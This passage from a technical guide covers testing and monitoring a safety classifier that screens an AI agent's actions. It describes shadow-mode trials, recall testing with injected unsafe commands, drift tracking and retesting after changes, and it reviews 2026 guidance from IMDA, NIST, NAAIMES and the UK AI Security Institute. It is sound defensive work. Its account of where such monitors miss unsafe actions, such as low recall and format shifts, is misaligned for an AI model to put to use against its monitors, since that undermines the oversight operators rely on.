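Before the classifier blocks anything, the company should run it on live traffic and only record its verdicts, while the existing safeguards stay in place. This run measures the number of alarms, the delay per check, and how often inputs exceed the length limit or outputs can't be parsed. It also gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate without labels. If only 1% of actions are unsafe and the classifier flags far more than that, nearly all the flagged actions must be safe, so the share of traffic it flags is close to its false-positive rate. The estimate is less accurate when false alarms are as rare as attacks, so reviewers then have to read the flagged cases.

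A trial run is a poor way to measure recall. At TS-Guard's JSON rates, about 12 of the 9,140 actions the classifier passed each day would be unsafe. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the passed actions at random would expect to find one or two unsafe ones. The company can instead insert known unsafe commands into a copy of the traffic, where nothing executes them, and count how many the classifier flags.

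### Monitoring and retesting

Once the classifier is blocking, the company should track the share of inputs flagged at each interface, along with average scores, input lengths, truncated inputs and unreadable outputs. Totals across interfaces can hide a problem, because a rise in shell alarms may coincide with a fall elsewhere. With an average of 860 alarms a day, chance alone would move the daily count by about 60 in either direction, and changes in what users do will add more variation.

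A jump in alarms could come from more attacks, new user tasks or a software update that changed the format. To tell these apart, the company can run a fixed set of paired cases every day and compare the verdicts with stored ones. The cases never change, so a shift in the verdicts beyond the usual noise must come from the classifier or the software around it. This is especially useful with hosted models, which a provider may update without notice.

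Different changes call for different tests.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Library, template or hosting service | Input log, parser check and stored cases |
| New tool, log layout or way of writing calls | Paired test with a placebo, then native cases and the threshold |
| Longer inputs | Truncation check, and the same cases inside longer text |
| New policy or question | New labels, native cases and the threshold |
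| New version of the classifier | Everything |

The agent's model also belongs on this list, since a new model may write commands in a different style even if the tools stay the same.

### Official guidance

The relevant government documents published in 2026 give little guidance on format. The most useful on this point is IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator. It recommends testing input and output filters as separate components, and retesting an application after significant changes, including new modes of interaction and new integrations. Its retesting table calls for repeating the tests "with same benchmarks" after such changes, but doesn't mention rewriting those benchmarks in the new format. A company that followed the table literally could rerun the same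 chat prompts, get the same good score, and still not know how well its filter handles shell commands.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, explain why more specific advice is scarce. For NIST, they held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI systems after release. Practitioners reported that they lacked performance baselines, good labelled data, trusted guidelines for monitoring methods, and agreed limits on how far a system may drift before someone steps in. Each of these would help a deployer notice a format problem, but the report's lists of gaps and barriers don't include changes in a classifier's input format.

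The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, does not cover this kind of test because it excludes safeguard testing and agent evaluations. NAAIMES notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. It refers readers to other work on the additional problems agents raise, including NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on a draft of that guidance until March 31, 2026.

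The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-principle, step-by-step plan for testing whether safeguards stop people from obtaining harmful information or actions. An older account of how the institute tests models, from October 2024, lists new tools and longer context windows among the changes that may call for another evaluation. Both changes also alter what a classifier receives, so it is sensible to retest the classifier as well as the model after either one.
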